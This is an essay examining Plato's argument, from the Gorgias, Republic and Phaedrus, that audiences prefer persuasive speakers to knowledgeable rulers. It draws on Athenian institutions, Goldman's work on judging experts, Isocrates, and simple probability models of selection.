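# Rhetorical skill versus wisdom: do audiences choose persuasive rulers over knowledgeable ones?

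## The claim and its Athenian setting

Rhetoric is skill in persuading an audience by speech, whether or not the speaker knows the subject. An old objection to democracy is that people who do not know how to rule will choose persuasive speakers over those who could govern well, because they can tell at once whether a speaker is persuasive but cannot directly see what the speaker knows. Plato gave this objection its classic form in the *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC named after a famous teacher of rhetoric. In it, Socrates imagines a doctor losing a contest to a pastry cook before a jury of children.

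Plato's *Republic* has a companion image of a ship whose owner is big and strong but hard of hearing, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. His sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation. They talk or drug him into giving up the helm, call that the true art of navigation, and dismiss anyone who studies winds and stars as a useless stargazer. In *Plato on Democracy*, Reid takes the owner to stand for the people, the sailors for the politicians and the stargazer for the philosopher. On his reading, Plato thinks most people lack both the knowledge to rule and the ability to recognize those who have it.

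The objection depends on four premises:

- Hidden knowledge: the audience cannot directly perceive who knows how to rule, but can perceive who persuades.
- Divergence: among those who seek to rule, persuasiveness does not reliably go with knowledge.
- Selection: audiences do choose by persuasiveness, or by some other presentation cue, meaning anything in a candidate's look, voice, manner or fluency that people notice without knowing the subject.
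- Cost: choosing in this way gives worse government than the available alternatives.

Each of these premises can hold or fail separately. An audience that cannot recognise knowledge still does well if the people who know most also speak best, in which case only the divergence premise fails. A city with many eloquent but ignorant speakers may ignore them and choose whoever won the last war. Or people may see which candidate knows more and still vote for the more entertaining one, so that the hidden-knowledge premise is false but the outcome is as bad as Plato feared. The cost premise is the easiest to overlook. Reid points out that the ship analogy counts against every way of appointing rulers other than by skill, and Plato himself alludes to it when he criticises oligarchies for reserving office for the rich. A persuasive ruler who knows little may still be better than one chosen by birth,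 wealth or chance.

### The assembly and its speakers

Plato had in mind the Athenian assembly, which Blackwell (2003), in *Athenian Democracy*, describes as the regular gathering of male citizens to debate and vote on decrees about everything from war and treaties to ferry boats. Women and slaves could not take part. After a sacrifice, a prayer and a curse on anyone who misled the people, a herald asked who wished to speak, and any citizen in good standing could mount the platform, including tradesmen. Most votes were by show of hands, which required daylight. Xenophon records a meeting that postponed a decision because it was too late in the day to see hands. Athens paid citizens to attend so that the poor could afford to leave their work. A council of 500, chosen by lot, prepared the agenda.

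The assembly's voters were never the whole citizen body, which numbered in the tens of thousands. They met on a hillside called the Pnyx, which according to Dickinson College Commentaries held about 6,000 people for much of the classical period and never more than about 13,500. Some decisions required a ballot and a quorum of 6,000. Blackwell infers that an emergency meeting, called overnight, drew mainly citizens who lived close to the city.

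Plato's own work suggests that this audience could sometimes recognise an expert. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates remarks that the assembly sends for builders when it discusses buildings and shipwrights when it discusses ships, and that anyone else who tries to advise it, however handsome or rich, gets laughed off the platform. But on governing the city, it will listen to a smith or a merchant as readily as a nobleman. So by Plato's own account the hidden-knowledge premise fails for shipbuilding, presumably because everyone knew who had built ships. The dispute is over whether ruling resembles shipbuilding. Protagoras replies that everybody has political skill, just as everybody can speak their native language. Plato rejects that answer in the *Republic*, where ruling becomes a profession that takes a lifetime to learn. Athenian practice lay between the two. As Reid notes, the city filled most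 offices by lot but elected its generals, because it held that command in war required expertise.

Much of the power in Athens lay outside these offices. Jordović (2026), in *The Golden Age of Athenian Democracy and the Origins of the Demagogue-Tyrant*, argues that a direct democracy without parties needed individual leaders, since citizens had no organisation to identify with and relied on particular men to put policy into words. Such a man could lead for years through his standing with the assembly. Rhodes (2013), in *Political activity in classical Athens*, however, quotes the historian Moses Finley, who thought only a naive observer could believe that Pericles, the dominant politician of the mid fifth century, came to a vital meeting with nothing but his intelligence, knowledge, charisma and oratory. If Finley is right, an assembly vote is an imperfect measure of persuasion, because some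 citizens voted for reasons unrelated to the speech.

Anyone who wanted to speak better could pay a sophist for lessons. The word "sophist" comes from *sophia*, which first meant skill in a craft such as carpentry and later wisdom in general. According to the newsletter series *Plato on "Therapy" and "Flattery"*, Greeks had earlier applied the name to the Seven Sages. By the late fifth century it meant a travelling teacher of higher studies who charged a substantial fee. Gorgias came to Athens from Sicily in 427 BC, leading an embassy from his native Leontini, and persuaded the assembly to form an alliance. The historian Diodorus adds that Gorgias was the first to devise rules of rhetoric and that he took 100 minas from his pupils. That was 10,000 drachmas, and a skilled worker earned roughly one drachma a day. Diodorus wrote some four centuries later, so the figure may be unreliable.

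The sophists' promises matter more here than their fees. Plato has Protagoras offer to teach his pupils good judgement in their own affairs and how to have the greatest influence on the city's, in speech and in action. In the *Meno*, a pupil of Gorgias says he admires his teacher for undertaking specifically to make people clever at speaking. If Protagoras could keep his promise, his lessons would have raised knowledge and persuasiveness together and made a gap between them less likely, whereas lessons in speaking alone would have made pupils more persuasive but no more knowledgeable.

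### Two words of abuse

"Sophist" became an insult fairly early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003), Plato's polemic was a major cause, but it built on existing popular hostility to sophists, and the Athenians put Socrates to death partly because they suspected he was a sophist who made the weaker argument the stronger. Sophistry has since come to mean argument made to seem right to its audience, regardless of whether it is right.

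The word "demagogue" has a longer and less settled history. The Greek *dēmagōgos* combines the words for "people" and "lead", and the earliest surviving word from this family appears in Aristophanes' comedy *Knights* (424 BC). Two characters are recruiting a sausage-seller to replace the politician Cleon, and they tell him that leading the people is no longer a job for an educated man of good character. The classicist Edith Hall, in *A Short History of the Term Demagogue* (2018), finds nothing negative in the word there. Jordović agrees that the word was neutral at first, but he takes the play as a sign that its meaning was becoming negative in the 420s. He cites a later line that associates leading the people with a repulsive voice, low birth and the morals of the marketplace.

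If the word "demagogue" was becoming negative, it did so slowly. Tuci (2021), in *Demagogues and Demagogy in the Attic Orators*, examined about thirty uses by Athenian orators, nearly all from the fourth century, and found praise, blame and neutral description. Isocrates called Pericles a good demagogue and an excellent orator, while Demosthenes' enemies used the word against him in speeches that accused him of taking bribes. One speech treats demagogues and holders of public office as separate groups, from which Tuci concludes that a demagogue might hold no office. Other scholars, including Saldutti, think the word was negative throughout the classical period and that the "good demagogue" was an abstraction nobody expected to meet. Tuci's view is more convincing, because a speaker who denied that his opponent was a good demagogue would have baffled listeners who thought the phrase a contradiction.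 Plato never uses the word, although in the *Republic* he describes a champion of the people who ends as a tyrant. Aristotle put demagogues in the same class as the flatterers of tyrants, and his sense is close to the modern one, a leader who gains power by flattering the people.

The word "demagogue" stayed neutral in English until the Civil War. Hall dates the change to early 1649, when a book published in the name of Charles I, ten days after his execution, blamed his fall on "the chief Demagogues and Patrones of Tumults". John Milton, answering for the other side, complained about "this Goblin word" and called the same men good patriots. Hall argues that the insult then influenced how historians read the Greek sources on Cleon. The two main witnesses against him, Aristophanes and Thucydides, both had personal reasons to dislike him, and his poorer supporters left no account of their own.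 The label is therefore weak evidence for either divergence or cost, since it often reflects only what a man's opponents thought of him, though this does not show that Cleon was a wise leader.

### Choosing the best speaker out of ten

A small calculation shows how much depends on the divergence premise. Suppose there are ten candidates whose knowledge and persuasiveness are both normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they rise together. A candidate with persuasiveness *p* then has an expected knowledge of *r* × *p*. The most persuasive of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so an audience that picks the best speaker gets an expected knowledge of 1.54*r*.

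At *r* = 0.5 the winner's expected knowledge is +0.77, which is more than about 78 per cent of the population has, though roughly one winner in five will still know less than the population mean. At *r* = 0 the expected knowledge is 0, the same as drawing lots would give. At *r* = −0.2 it is −0.31, which is worse than drawing lots. More candidates magnify the effect in either direction. With a hundred candidates, the three figures become +1.25, 0 and −0.50.

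Choosing by eloquence therefore beats choosing by lot whenever *r* is positive, even if the audience cannot judge knowledge at all. Plato's doctor and cook are a case of strongly negative *r*, but the premise that knowledge is hidden does not imply that real candidates are like that. How serious the worry is depends on the size of *r* and on the alternative method. A perfect judge of knowledge would obtain +1.54, so at *r* = 0.5 the audience forgoes half of the possible gain. If a city could instead rank candidates by their record in lesser offices, and such records correlated with knowledge at 0.6, that method would yield +0.92. Choosing by eloquence at *r* = 0.5 would then be worse than the alternative but still better than chance.

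Training and the decision to stand are both likely to make *r* lower among would-be rulers than among people in general. If paid lessons can make people more persuasive without making them more knowledgeable, and come to account for half of the variation in persuasiveness, an *r* of 0.5 falls to 0.35 and the expected gain from 0.77 to 0.54. If the lessons appeal most to those who know least, *r* could drop below zero. The decision to stand matters because candidates may differ from other citizens. Suppose *r* is 0.5 among all citizens, but only those in the top tenth on the sum of the two qualities stand. Candidates who are weak in one quality must then be very strong in the other, and the correlation among candidates is about −0.33. The best speaker among them will on average know less than a candidate drawn by lot, but much more than a citizen drawn by lot from the whole city.

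The example leaves out rulers' motives. A man may understand finance and war thoroughly and use that knowledge for his own benefit. Plato criticized orators as much for aiming to please people as for being ignorant.

### Evidence that bears on the premises

No single kind of evidence reaches all four premises.

- Philosophical argument, including the replies of the teachers of rhetoric, can test whether persuading well already requires knowing one's subject. It cannot supply a value for *r*.
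- Ancient history offers real decisions with known and sometimes disastrous results, which bear on selection and cost, though the cases are few and the witnesses partial.
- Constitutions show which alternatives to direct choice by an audience people have actually tried, and so what the cost premise has to compare.
- With economic models one can work out when an audience that cannot see knowledge could still infer it from what candidates do or risk.
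- Laboratory experiments can set tasks with right answers and measure both whom a group follows and whether that person knew.
- Election studies test selection on real votes, but rarely have a good measure of how well the winner went on to govern.
- Experiments on persuasion that vary a speaker's skill and information separately are the most direct test of divergence.

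## The doctor and the orator in Plato's Gorgias

The contest between the doctor and the cook comes in the middle of a longer argument that begins with a boast about doctors and ends with Socrates predicting his own trial. Scholars cite Plato by the page numbers of a 1578 edition, so a reference such as 456b–c refers to the same passage in any translation.

### The boast

Gorgias tells Socrates that he teaches the ability to persuade judges, councillors and assemblies, and that anyone who has it will have the doctor as his slave (452d–e). Socrates then distinguishes persuasion that produces knowledge, as when a teacher teaches arithmetic, from persuasion that produces only belief, which can be false (454c–455a). Gorgias agrees that orators produce only belief in courts and assemblies, and he accepts Socrates' explanation that nobody could teach so many people about such important matters in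 a short time.

But a city appointing a doctor or a shipbuilder wants the most skilful one, so Socrates asks in Plato's *Gorgias* what an orator could advise it about (455b–d). Gorgias replies that Athens built its walls and harbours on the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, not of its craftsmen. He adds that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them when the doctor could not. He then boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed in speech before any city's assembly for the post of public physician, the assembly would pass over the doctor and choose the orator if he wanted the job (456b–c). He says the same would happen with any other profession.

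Gorgias gives two examples of the power of rhetoric, but they have opposite results. In the first, an orator persuades a patient to accept the treatment a doctor has already chosen. In the second, an orator who knows nothing about medicine persuades an assembly to choose him over the doctor. Gorgias sees the danger and compares rhetoric to boxing, where people should blame a pupil who hits his father, not the trainer (456d–457c).

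Socrates draws out what the boast implies (459a–c). The orator is more convincing than the doctor "to the crowd", which means to the ignorant, since he would not convince people who know medicine. Because the orator is not a doctor himself, it follows that an ignorant speaker is more convincing to an ignorant audience than an expert is. The orator needs only a device that makes him look more knowledgeable than the experts. Gorgias calls this a great convenience, because it spares him from learning the other arts.

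This exchange proves less than readers often take from it. Socrates draws a consequence from the boast without testing whether it is true, and Gorgias, who makes it, sells lessons in rhetoric. Even if the boast is true, it shows only that an ignorant man can win, not that orators are usually ignorant or that a doctor who took the same lessons would still lose. It implies that the correlation *r* between knowledge and persuasiveness is below 1, but *r* could still be 0.8 or −0.3.

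Gorgias loses the argument on another point. He says that he will teach a pupil what is just if the pupil doesn't already know (460a). Socrates then gets him to agree that whoever has learned justice is just and never wishes to do wrong. This contradicts Gorgias's earlier claim that an orator, like a boxer, can misuse his skill. His pupil Polus protests that Gorgias said he would teach justice out of shame, since nobody would deny knowing what it is.

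### Craft and knack

Polus then demands Socrates' own definition. Socrates replies that rhetoric is no craft at all, only a knack of giving pleasure that people pick up by experience (462b–c). He has two tests for a craft (464c–465a). It aims at what is best for the thing it cares for, and its practitioner can explain what he applies and why it works. A cook knows that a dish pleases people but has no account of what it does to the body. Socrates sets out four crafts and four knacks that imitate them:

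| What needs care | Craft | Knack that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| The body, to keep it in condition | Gymnastics | Cosmetics |
| The body, to cure it | Medicine | Cookery |
| The soul, to keep it in condition | Legislation | Sophistry |
| The soul, to cure it | Justice | Rhetoric |

Socrates says that rhetoric is to justice as cookery is to medicine. He admits that people confuse rhetoric with sophistry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the distinction unclear both in Plato and in history. Many English translations call the cook a pastry cook, but the Greek word means someone who makes the tasty dishes that people ate with their bread.

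Socrates says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before boys, or before men as foolish as boys, over which of them understood good and bad food, the doctor would starve to death (464d–e). The boys are asked who understands food, and they get it wrong because they judge by taste.

A practice can pass one of the two tests for a craft and fail the other. A speaker might work out why flattery succeeds, and so pass the test of explanation, while still aiming only to please. A village healer might meet the test of aim by curing people for years without being able to say how. The test of aim matters more to the claim that persuasive rulers govern badly, since flattery that a speaker can explain would do at least as much harm as instinctive flattery.

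### The statesmen and the children's court

Late in the dialogue Socrates applies the comparison to real politicians. He is now arguing with Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian who admires the great leaders of the past, Themistocles, Cimon, Miltiades and Pericles. Socrates asks whether any of them made the citizens better. In Plato's telling, he says that the Athenians honoured Pericles at first, but convicted him of embezzlement and nearly condemned him to death at the end of his life, when he had supposedly improved them (516a). Socrates argues that a herdsman whose animals grew wilder in his care would be a bad herdsman.

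Socrates grants that these men were cleverer than present leaders at providing ships, walls and arsenals (517b–c). But he says they were hardly better at redirecting the city's desires, which he considers a good citizen's only business. People think such men made Athens great, but Socrates says the city is swollen and festering (518e–519a). He predicts that when the illness breaks out, people will blame whoever is advising them then and go on praising the men who caused it.

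Two claims in this passage fit badly with the rest of the argument. Socrates says that the old leaders practised neither true rhetoric nor the flattering kind, since otherwise the people would not have thrown them out (517a). If he is right, the Athenians followed Pericles for many years without being won by flattery, which counts against the selection premise. Socrates also claims that no city ever ruins its leader unjustly, because a leader who had made the citizens just would have nothing to fear from them (519b–c). By that rule, his own conviction in 399 BC would show that he had failed to improve the Athenians. Plato could answer that Socrates never led the city and talked only with individuals, but the rule is still too strong. Just as a doctor may treat a patient well and still lose him, a leader may have too little time, or too many opponents, to change a whole people.

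At 521d–522a, Socrates foresees his trial. He calls himself one of the few Athenians, perhaps the only one, to attempt the true art of politics. Because he does not speak to please, he expects to have nothing to say in court. He compares himself to a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children. The cook will tell the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and gives them bitter drinks, while the cook gave them every kind of treat. If the doctor answers truthfully that he did it all for their health, the jury will howl at him.

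### Companion passages

Plato explains in the *Charmides* (170–171) why the children cannot correct their mistake. To find out whether a man is a doctor, one has to ask him about health and disease and check that his answers are true and his treatments correct. Only someone who knows medicine can do that. Socrates makes a similar argument in the *Ion* when he questions a professional reciter of Homer. To judge that Homer speaks better about war than other poets, the reciter would have to understand war.

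Taken literally, the *Charmides* argument would mean that only a shipwright could choose a shipwright. Yet the assembly in the *Protagoras* (319b–d) chooses one. The two passages are compatible if the assembly judges a shipwright by something other than what he says, such as whether his last ship floated. The *Charmides* argument would then show only that people without a skill can't identify an expert by examining him, and they could still judge him by his results.

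The *Republic* also shows how the flatterer learns his trade. Besides the ship and its quarrelling sailors (488), Socrates describes a man who keeps a large, strong beast (493a–c). The keeper learns by long experience how to approach it and which sounds calm or enrage it. He calls this wisdom and sets up as a teacher, though he doesn't know which of the beast's desires are good. He calls whatever it enjoys good and whatever annoys it bad, so he serves the beast as much as he controls it. A flatterer likewise gives the people more of what they already want, so how badly he governs depends on how bad their wishes are.

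### The argument in seven steps

Put together, these passages give the following argument.

1. Governing well takes knowledge of what is good for citizens, as healing takes knowledge of what is good for bodies.
2. People who lack this knowledge cannot tell from speeches who has it.
3. They can tell what pleases them, and they take the pleasant for the good.
4. What is good for them is often unpleasant.
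5. So a speaker who aims to please will usually persuade them better than one who knows what is best and says it.
6. So an assembly of such people will choose the flatterer over the expert.
7. The flatterer will govern worse than the expert would have done.

Step 2 is the hidden-knowledge premise and step 5 gives Plato's reason for divergence. Steps 6 and 7 are selection and cost.

The argument depends less on step 4 than the bitter medicine suggests. Suppose an assembly is considering ten proposals, one of which is best, and how pleasant a proposal sounds is unrelated to how good it is. A speaker who must recommend the best proposal will also have the most pleasant one only one time in ten. A flatterer can always pick the most pleasant, so nine times in ten he has the more attractive speech. His advantage comes from being free to recommend any proposal, and it would disappear only if the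 best proposal were always the most pleasant. The example assumes that listeners care only about pleasantness. It also ignores the expert's freedom to present his proposal attractively, which Plato considers in the *Phaedrus*.

### Whether ruling has experts

Most democrats would object to step 1. Patients and doctors agree that the aim is health, but citizens disagree about what the city should aim at, and people who have thought hard about justice disagree as much as anyone. Some philosophers conclude from such disagreement that no one can claim moral expertise, because a person who learns that equally capable people reject his view no longer knows that it is true.

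Plato's best reply is that disagreement among people who lack a craft is no evidence either way about whether the craft exists. Patients also quarrelled about diet before anyone understood nutrition. He can add that much of ruling plainly has experts, as he concedes in his remarks about walls and arsenals. But he denies that skill in supplying ships includes knowing whether the city should want them.

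That reply defends the possibility of experts but doesn't show that any are available. Socrates can name only himself as a candidate, and he says that he *attempts* the political art, not that he has mastered it. If no Athenian has the knowledge, the assembly never rejects a doctor in favour of a cook. It chooses among orators who are all cooks in Socrates' sense, although some know a good deal about harbours. Steps 1 to 5 could then all be true without the city suffering any loss at step 7, because there would be no expert who could have governed it.

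### Whether citizens are like children

Unlike the boys in the story, adults go to doctors. They have seen bitter medicine work, and they pay for it. Socrates assumes at 455b that a city appointing a doctor looks for the most skilful, while Gorgias thinks an orator could talk it out of that. The comparison with children therefore fails for medicine, the profession Plato uses to make it.

Plato prepares a good answer at 464a, where he notes that many people seem to be in good physical condition when only a doctor or a trainer could see that they are not. A man with a fever knows that he is ill and notices when he recovers, but the citizens of a swollen city feel well. On this reading, citizens are childish because of their situation, not their intelligence. A child who has never connected the medicine with the recovery has no reason to prefer the doctor, and adults are in the same position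 wherever the effects of a decision are slow or hard to trace to whoever recommended it.

This makes the comparison more plausible but narrower. It applies better to the long-run effects of empire on the Athenians' character than to whether a general lost a recent battle. The hidden-knowledge premise would then hold for only some parts of government.

### Whether pleasure does the persuading

Steps 3 and 5 depend on a theory about how speeches work. Moss (2004) argues in *Pleasure, Persuasion and the Good in Plato's "Gorgias"* that for Plato, rhetoric persuades because it is pleasant. People want to have their values and way of life confirmed. Rhetoric satisfies that desire, but Socrates' questioning frustrates it, so he repeatedly fails to persuade the people he is talking to. At 513c, for example, Callicles says that Socrates seems to be right but that he is still not quite convinced.

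The theory that speakers persuade by giving pleasure has difficulty explaining the patient at the beginning of the dialogue, whom Gorgias persuaded to accept surgery without anaesthetic. Speakers also win votes by frightening or angering their audience. Plato could reply that even a frightening speech gratifies listeners if it tells them they were right about who their enemies are. That is often true, but the more broadly we define pleasure, the less the theory predicts. If any successful speech counts as pleasant because it succeeded, step 5 is true by definition and gives no reason to expect the ignorant to outdo the expert. The narrower claim that speakers gain by telling people what they already believe is more useful because evidence could show it to be false.

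### Whether Plato is fair to Gorgias

A few of the real Gorgias's writings survive, and they support much of Plato's portrait. In his *Encomium of Helen*, a showpiece defending Helen of Troy, he compares the effect of speech on the soul to that of drugs on the body, some of which end an illness and others a life. He also remarks that a single speech can delight and persuade a large crowd because it is skilfully written, not because it is true. Socrates gets Plato's Gorgias to accept a similar position at 459. But the real Gorgias calls the *Helen* a plaything in its last line, so it may not reflect what he taught.

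Gorgias's admission that he teaches justice (460a) is harder to believe. In the *Meno*, a pupil who admires him for teaching only clever speaking adds that he never promised to teach virtue and laughed at those who did (95c). If so, the real Gorgias would probably have refused to make the admission, and Socrates could not have begun his refutation. Polus's complaint that Gorgias made it out of shame suggests that Plato knew this. No other source reports the boast about the public physician, so it is poor evidence that such a contest ever took place. Plato's argument does not depend on these points, however. It requires a skill that works without knowledge of the subject, and Gorgias claims there is one in the *Helen*.

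### Whether a wiser orator would help

If ignorance and flattery are the trouble, an obvious remedy is an orator who knows what is best and says it. Socrates mentions such a noble rhetoric at 503a–b, but neither he nor Callicles can name anyone who has practised it. Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato’s Gorgias?*, argues that Socrates rejects the whole role of persuading crowds in courts and assemblies, even for himself, though his motives would be good. Dow takes "true politics" to be Socrates' name for his own philosophical conversations. Irani, in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato*, finds that Socrates does not object in principle to long speeches that serve understanding. The two views are compatible, since Dow allows for long speeches in other settings.

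On Dow's reading, better orators would not remove the problem, because a large audience that lacks knowledge has no time to acquire it. That seems right as a reading of the text, but as an argument about government it requires too much knowledge of the audience. Plato himself distinguishes true belief from false (454d). An assembly can choose well by believing the right speaker, even if it does not know why his policy is right, and people might manage that without learning his subject.

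### Judging experts by how they argue

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up this possibility and credits the *Charmides* with posing the problem directly. He imagines a novice listening to two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. Many of their statements are *esoteric*, meaning the novice cannot check them. The novice therefore has little hope of what Goldman calls direct justification, which means accepting a conclusion because one has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support it.

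Indirect justification is easier to get. Suppose one speaker has an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages to rebut him. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but he can see the pattern, and the first speaker's superior knowledge might be the best explanation of it. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and regards it as a sign of expertise, though not a conclusive one. He trusts quick and smooth replies much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that a speaker's demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay high prices for it, as they did in the time of the sophists.

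Goldman says that he does not mean mere debating skill, but a novice probably cannot tell the difference. A speaker willing to invent things can always produce a rebuttal, and the novice sees only that he produced one. How well winning a debate indicates knowledge then depends on how common such speakers are. Suppose the more knowledgeable speaker wins 80 per cent of debates against an untrained opponent but only 40 per cent against a trained one. If half of all debates involve a trained opponent, the more knowledgeable speaker wins 60 per cent of the time. If three quarters do, the figure is 50 per cent, and the novice learns nothing from who won.

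The form of the debate also matters. Speakers in the Athenian assembly mostly gave speeches one after another, which made it easy to ignore an awkward point. Socrates insists that Polus give up long speeches and either ask or answer questions (461d–462a). In that kind of exchange, listeners can see at once who has no reply, so Goldman's sign should be more reliable there than in the assembly.

Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence:

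- Other experts may agree with one side. Goldman warns that a guru's followers add nothing if they would repeat whatever he believed. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this warning is not true in general, so numbers may help a novice more often than Goldman allows.
- Third parties may vouch for a speaker, for instance through formal qualifications. Athens had none for politicians.
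- One speaker may have an interest in being believed. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those that drug companies sponsored. The test is less use in an election, where every candidate wants to win.
- A speaker may have been right before. Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best evidence.

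Critics have since objected, echoing the argument of the *Charmides*, that applying such tests well itself takes expertise. A novice has to know which qualifications indicate expertise and which interests distort judgement. The objection is weakest against track records. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Even people who know no astronomy can recognise that someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack. Similarly, a patient can tell that he has recovered without knowing any medicine.

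For choosing rulers, Plato's best answer to Goldman is his prediction at 519a that the harm a popular leader does may appear only after his death, and that the citizens will blame his successors for it. Voters who judged by results would then punish the wrong people and look for another leader like the one who caused the trouble. How far this defeats Goldman's proposal depends on the decision. A lost fleet or an empty treasury usually shows within a few years, but damage to the citizens' character, which worried Plato most, may never produce a result that they would recognise as bad.

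## Joining eloquence to wisdom, from the Phaedrus to Quintilian

Several ancient writers agreed that an ignorant orator is dangerous and concluded that orators ought to be wise. Plato developed one version of this argument himself, and the Athenian teacher Isocrates, Plato's pupil Aristotle, and the Romans Cicero and Quintilian developed others over the next four and a half centuries.

A speaker can acquire the knowledge he lacks, but his listeners may still be unable to tell him from a rival who hasn't. Making orators wiser therefore protects a city only if nearly all of them become wise, if wisdom makes an orator more persuasive than his unwise rivals, or if listeners have some independent way to tell who is wise.

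### Selling a donkey as a horse

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Fowler, 1914), Phaedrus has heard that an orator need not know what is really just, only what will seem just to the crowd that judges. Socrates answers by imagining that he urges Phaedrus to buy a horse and fight the invaders, though neither of them knows what a horse is (260b–d). Socrates knows only that Phaedrus believes a horse is the tame animal with the longest ears, so he composes a serious speech praising the donkey, calling it a horse and recommending it for carrying baggage and riding into battle. Phaedrus finds this ridiculous. Socrates says that an orator does something worse when he does not know good from evil, studies the opinions of an equally ignorant city, and persuades its people to do evil by calling it good.

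This speaker is mistaken, unlike the cook in the *Gorgias*, who flatters his audience. But suppose a breeder who knows horses also offers Phaedrus an animal, one with short ears. Phaedrus expects a horse to have long ears, so the breeder has to correct him before selling him anything, while the man with the donkey already has what Phaedrus expects. The breeder's knowledge makes his advice better but no easier to accept.

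Socrates then argues on behalf of rhetoric that nobody has to study speaking in ignorance of the truth, and that a sensible pupil learns the truth first, but that without rhetoric his knowledge will not persuade (260d). Gorgias's brother, the doctor whose patients refused surgery, had this difficulty.

Plato goes further and argues that even a liar needs to know the truth (261e–262c). A skilled speaker can make the same act look just at one time and unjust at another. Listeners are easiest to deceive when two things differ only a little, so he leads them from one thing to its opposite by small steps. To choose the steps, he must know exactly how things resemble each other. Since nobody can judge how closely something resembles the truth without knowing the truth, Plato concludes that a speaker who has only opinions has no art of rhetoric.

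If this argument worked, we would have reason to expect that more knowledgeable speakers tend to be more persuasive. But a speaker can also find the small steps by trial and error, as the keeper in the *Republic* learned which sounds calmed his beast. Socrates would call that a knack, but it would deceive listeners just as well as knowledge would.

The argument also assumes that people are convinced by what resembles the truth. Tisias, an early Sicilian teacher of rhetoric, held that speakers should aim at the probable, which he defined as what most people think. Plato reports his example of a weak but brave man who beats up a strong coward and steals his cloak (273b–c). According to Tisias, neither man should tell the truth in court, so knowing what happened doesn't help them. The coward should claim that there was more than one attacker, and the thief should ask how a little man like him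 could have attacked such a big one.

Socrates replies that the probable convinces people because it resembles the truth, so whoever knows the truth will be best at finding resemblances (273d). This is plausible where popular beliefs are mostly accurate, but where people are mistaken, as Phaedrus is about horses, a speaker does better by knowing what they wrongly believe. If Socrates is right, the most knowledgeable speakers would be the most persuasive, but they would also be the most dangerous liars, so the city would be safe only if its experts were honest.

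Socrates adds that everyone means the same thing by "iron" or "silver", while people disagree with each other, and with themselves, about justice and goodness (263a–b). Phaedrus agrees that rhetoric has more power on subjects where people disagree. This fits the contrast in the *Protagoras* between the assembly's debates on shipbuilding and its debates on governing.

### What a real art of speech would require

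Socrates compares the authors of rhetorical handbooks to a man who can warm patients, cool them or make them vomit, and who claims on that basis to be a doctor (268a–c). Real doctors would ask whether he also knew whom to treat, when, and how much. Plato has Socrates set out what a genuine art of speech would demand instead (270b–272b, 277b–c):

- The speaker must know the truth about each subject, define it, and divide it into kinds until no further division is possible.
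- He must know what forms the human soul takes and what affects each of them.
- He must match kinds of speech to kinds of soul and be able to explain why a given speech persuades one person and not another.
- He must recognise these kinds of people when he meets them, and know when to speak, when to keep silent, and when to be brief or to appeal to pity.

This kind of rhetoric would pass the test of explanation that Socrates set in the *Gorgias*. In that dialogue he denied that Pericles made anyone better, but in the *Phaedrus* he calls Pericles the most perfect orator and credits his success partly to what he learned about nature and mind from the philosopher Anaxagoras (269e–270a).

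Socrates' requirements for a speaker suit a private conversation better than an assembly. A speaker may work out what sort of man Phaedrus is, but a meeting of 6,000 contains every sort. Socrates also admits that the training is long and says a sensible man would undertake it to please the gods, not other people (273e). Ambitious politicians would take the shorter route, so few speakers would ever qualify, and listeners would have to identify them.

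Phaedrus shows how hard that is. After Socrates' second speech on love, Phaedrus says it was much more beautiful than the first and worries that Lysias, the professional speechwriter he admires, will look poor beside it (257c). According to an editor's introduction to the *Phaedrus*, the philosophical theories in this speech are only resemblances, which Socrates uses to draw Phaedrus from an indiscriminate love of rhetoric towards philosophy. Socrates, the wise speaker, wins Phaedrus over with the beauty of his speech, and a sophist might have done the same.

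Scholars differ over how much political hope to take from the dialogue. A translator's introduction to the *Phaedrus* reads the *Gorgias* as showing why society needs a philosophical rhetoric, and the *Phaedrus* as exploring how one could work over many generations to benefit both philosophy and political society. Andrew Scholtz, in Binghamton University's *Plato Phaedrus* (2025), agrees that Socrates gives rhetoric more of a chance here, but asks whether those who guide the people would serve the people's interests or their own. His doubt seems justified, because a speaker could meet every requirement on the list and still serve himself, as the argument about the deceiver allows.

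The dialogue does offer listeners one hint. Socrates complains that a written speech always gives the same answer, whatever one asks it (275d), and he calls a writer a philosopher only if he can defend his work in discussion (278c–d). An audience could apply that test by questioning its speakers, which would soon expose anyone reciting a speech bought from Lysias.

### Good judgement and a good name

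Near the end of the *Phaedrus*, Socrates predicts a great future for the young Isocrates, who he says has "something of philosophy" in his mind (279a). The real Isocrates later ran a famous school of rhetoric in Athens and rejected Plato's idea of wisdom. In the *Antidosis* (translated by Norlin, 1929), a speech written for an imaginary trial, he defends his career and argues that people cannot attain a science that would tell them for certain what to do or say. He therefore considers a man wise if his conjectures generally arrive at the best course (271).

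If that is right, an assembly never has the chance to reject a true expert in ruling. It chooses between better and worse guessers, whom it can judge by their records. Suppose one adviser is right seven times in ten and another five times in ten. After ten decisions each, the better adviser will have more successes about 76 per cent of the time, the two will be tied about 12 per cent of the time, and the worse adviser will be ahead about 12 per cent of the time. The better adviser's chance of being ahead reaches 95 per cent only after nearly forty decisions each. A city can judge advice on routine business this way, but it fights too few wars during a politician's career to judge advice on war. Citizens would also have to agree afterwards on which advice had been right.

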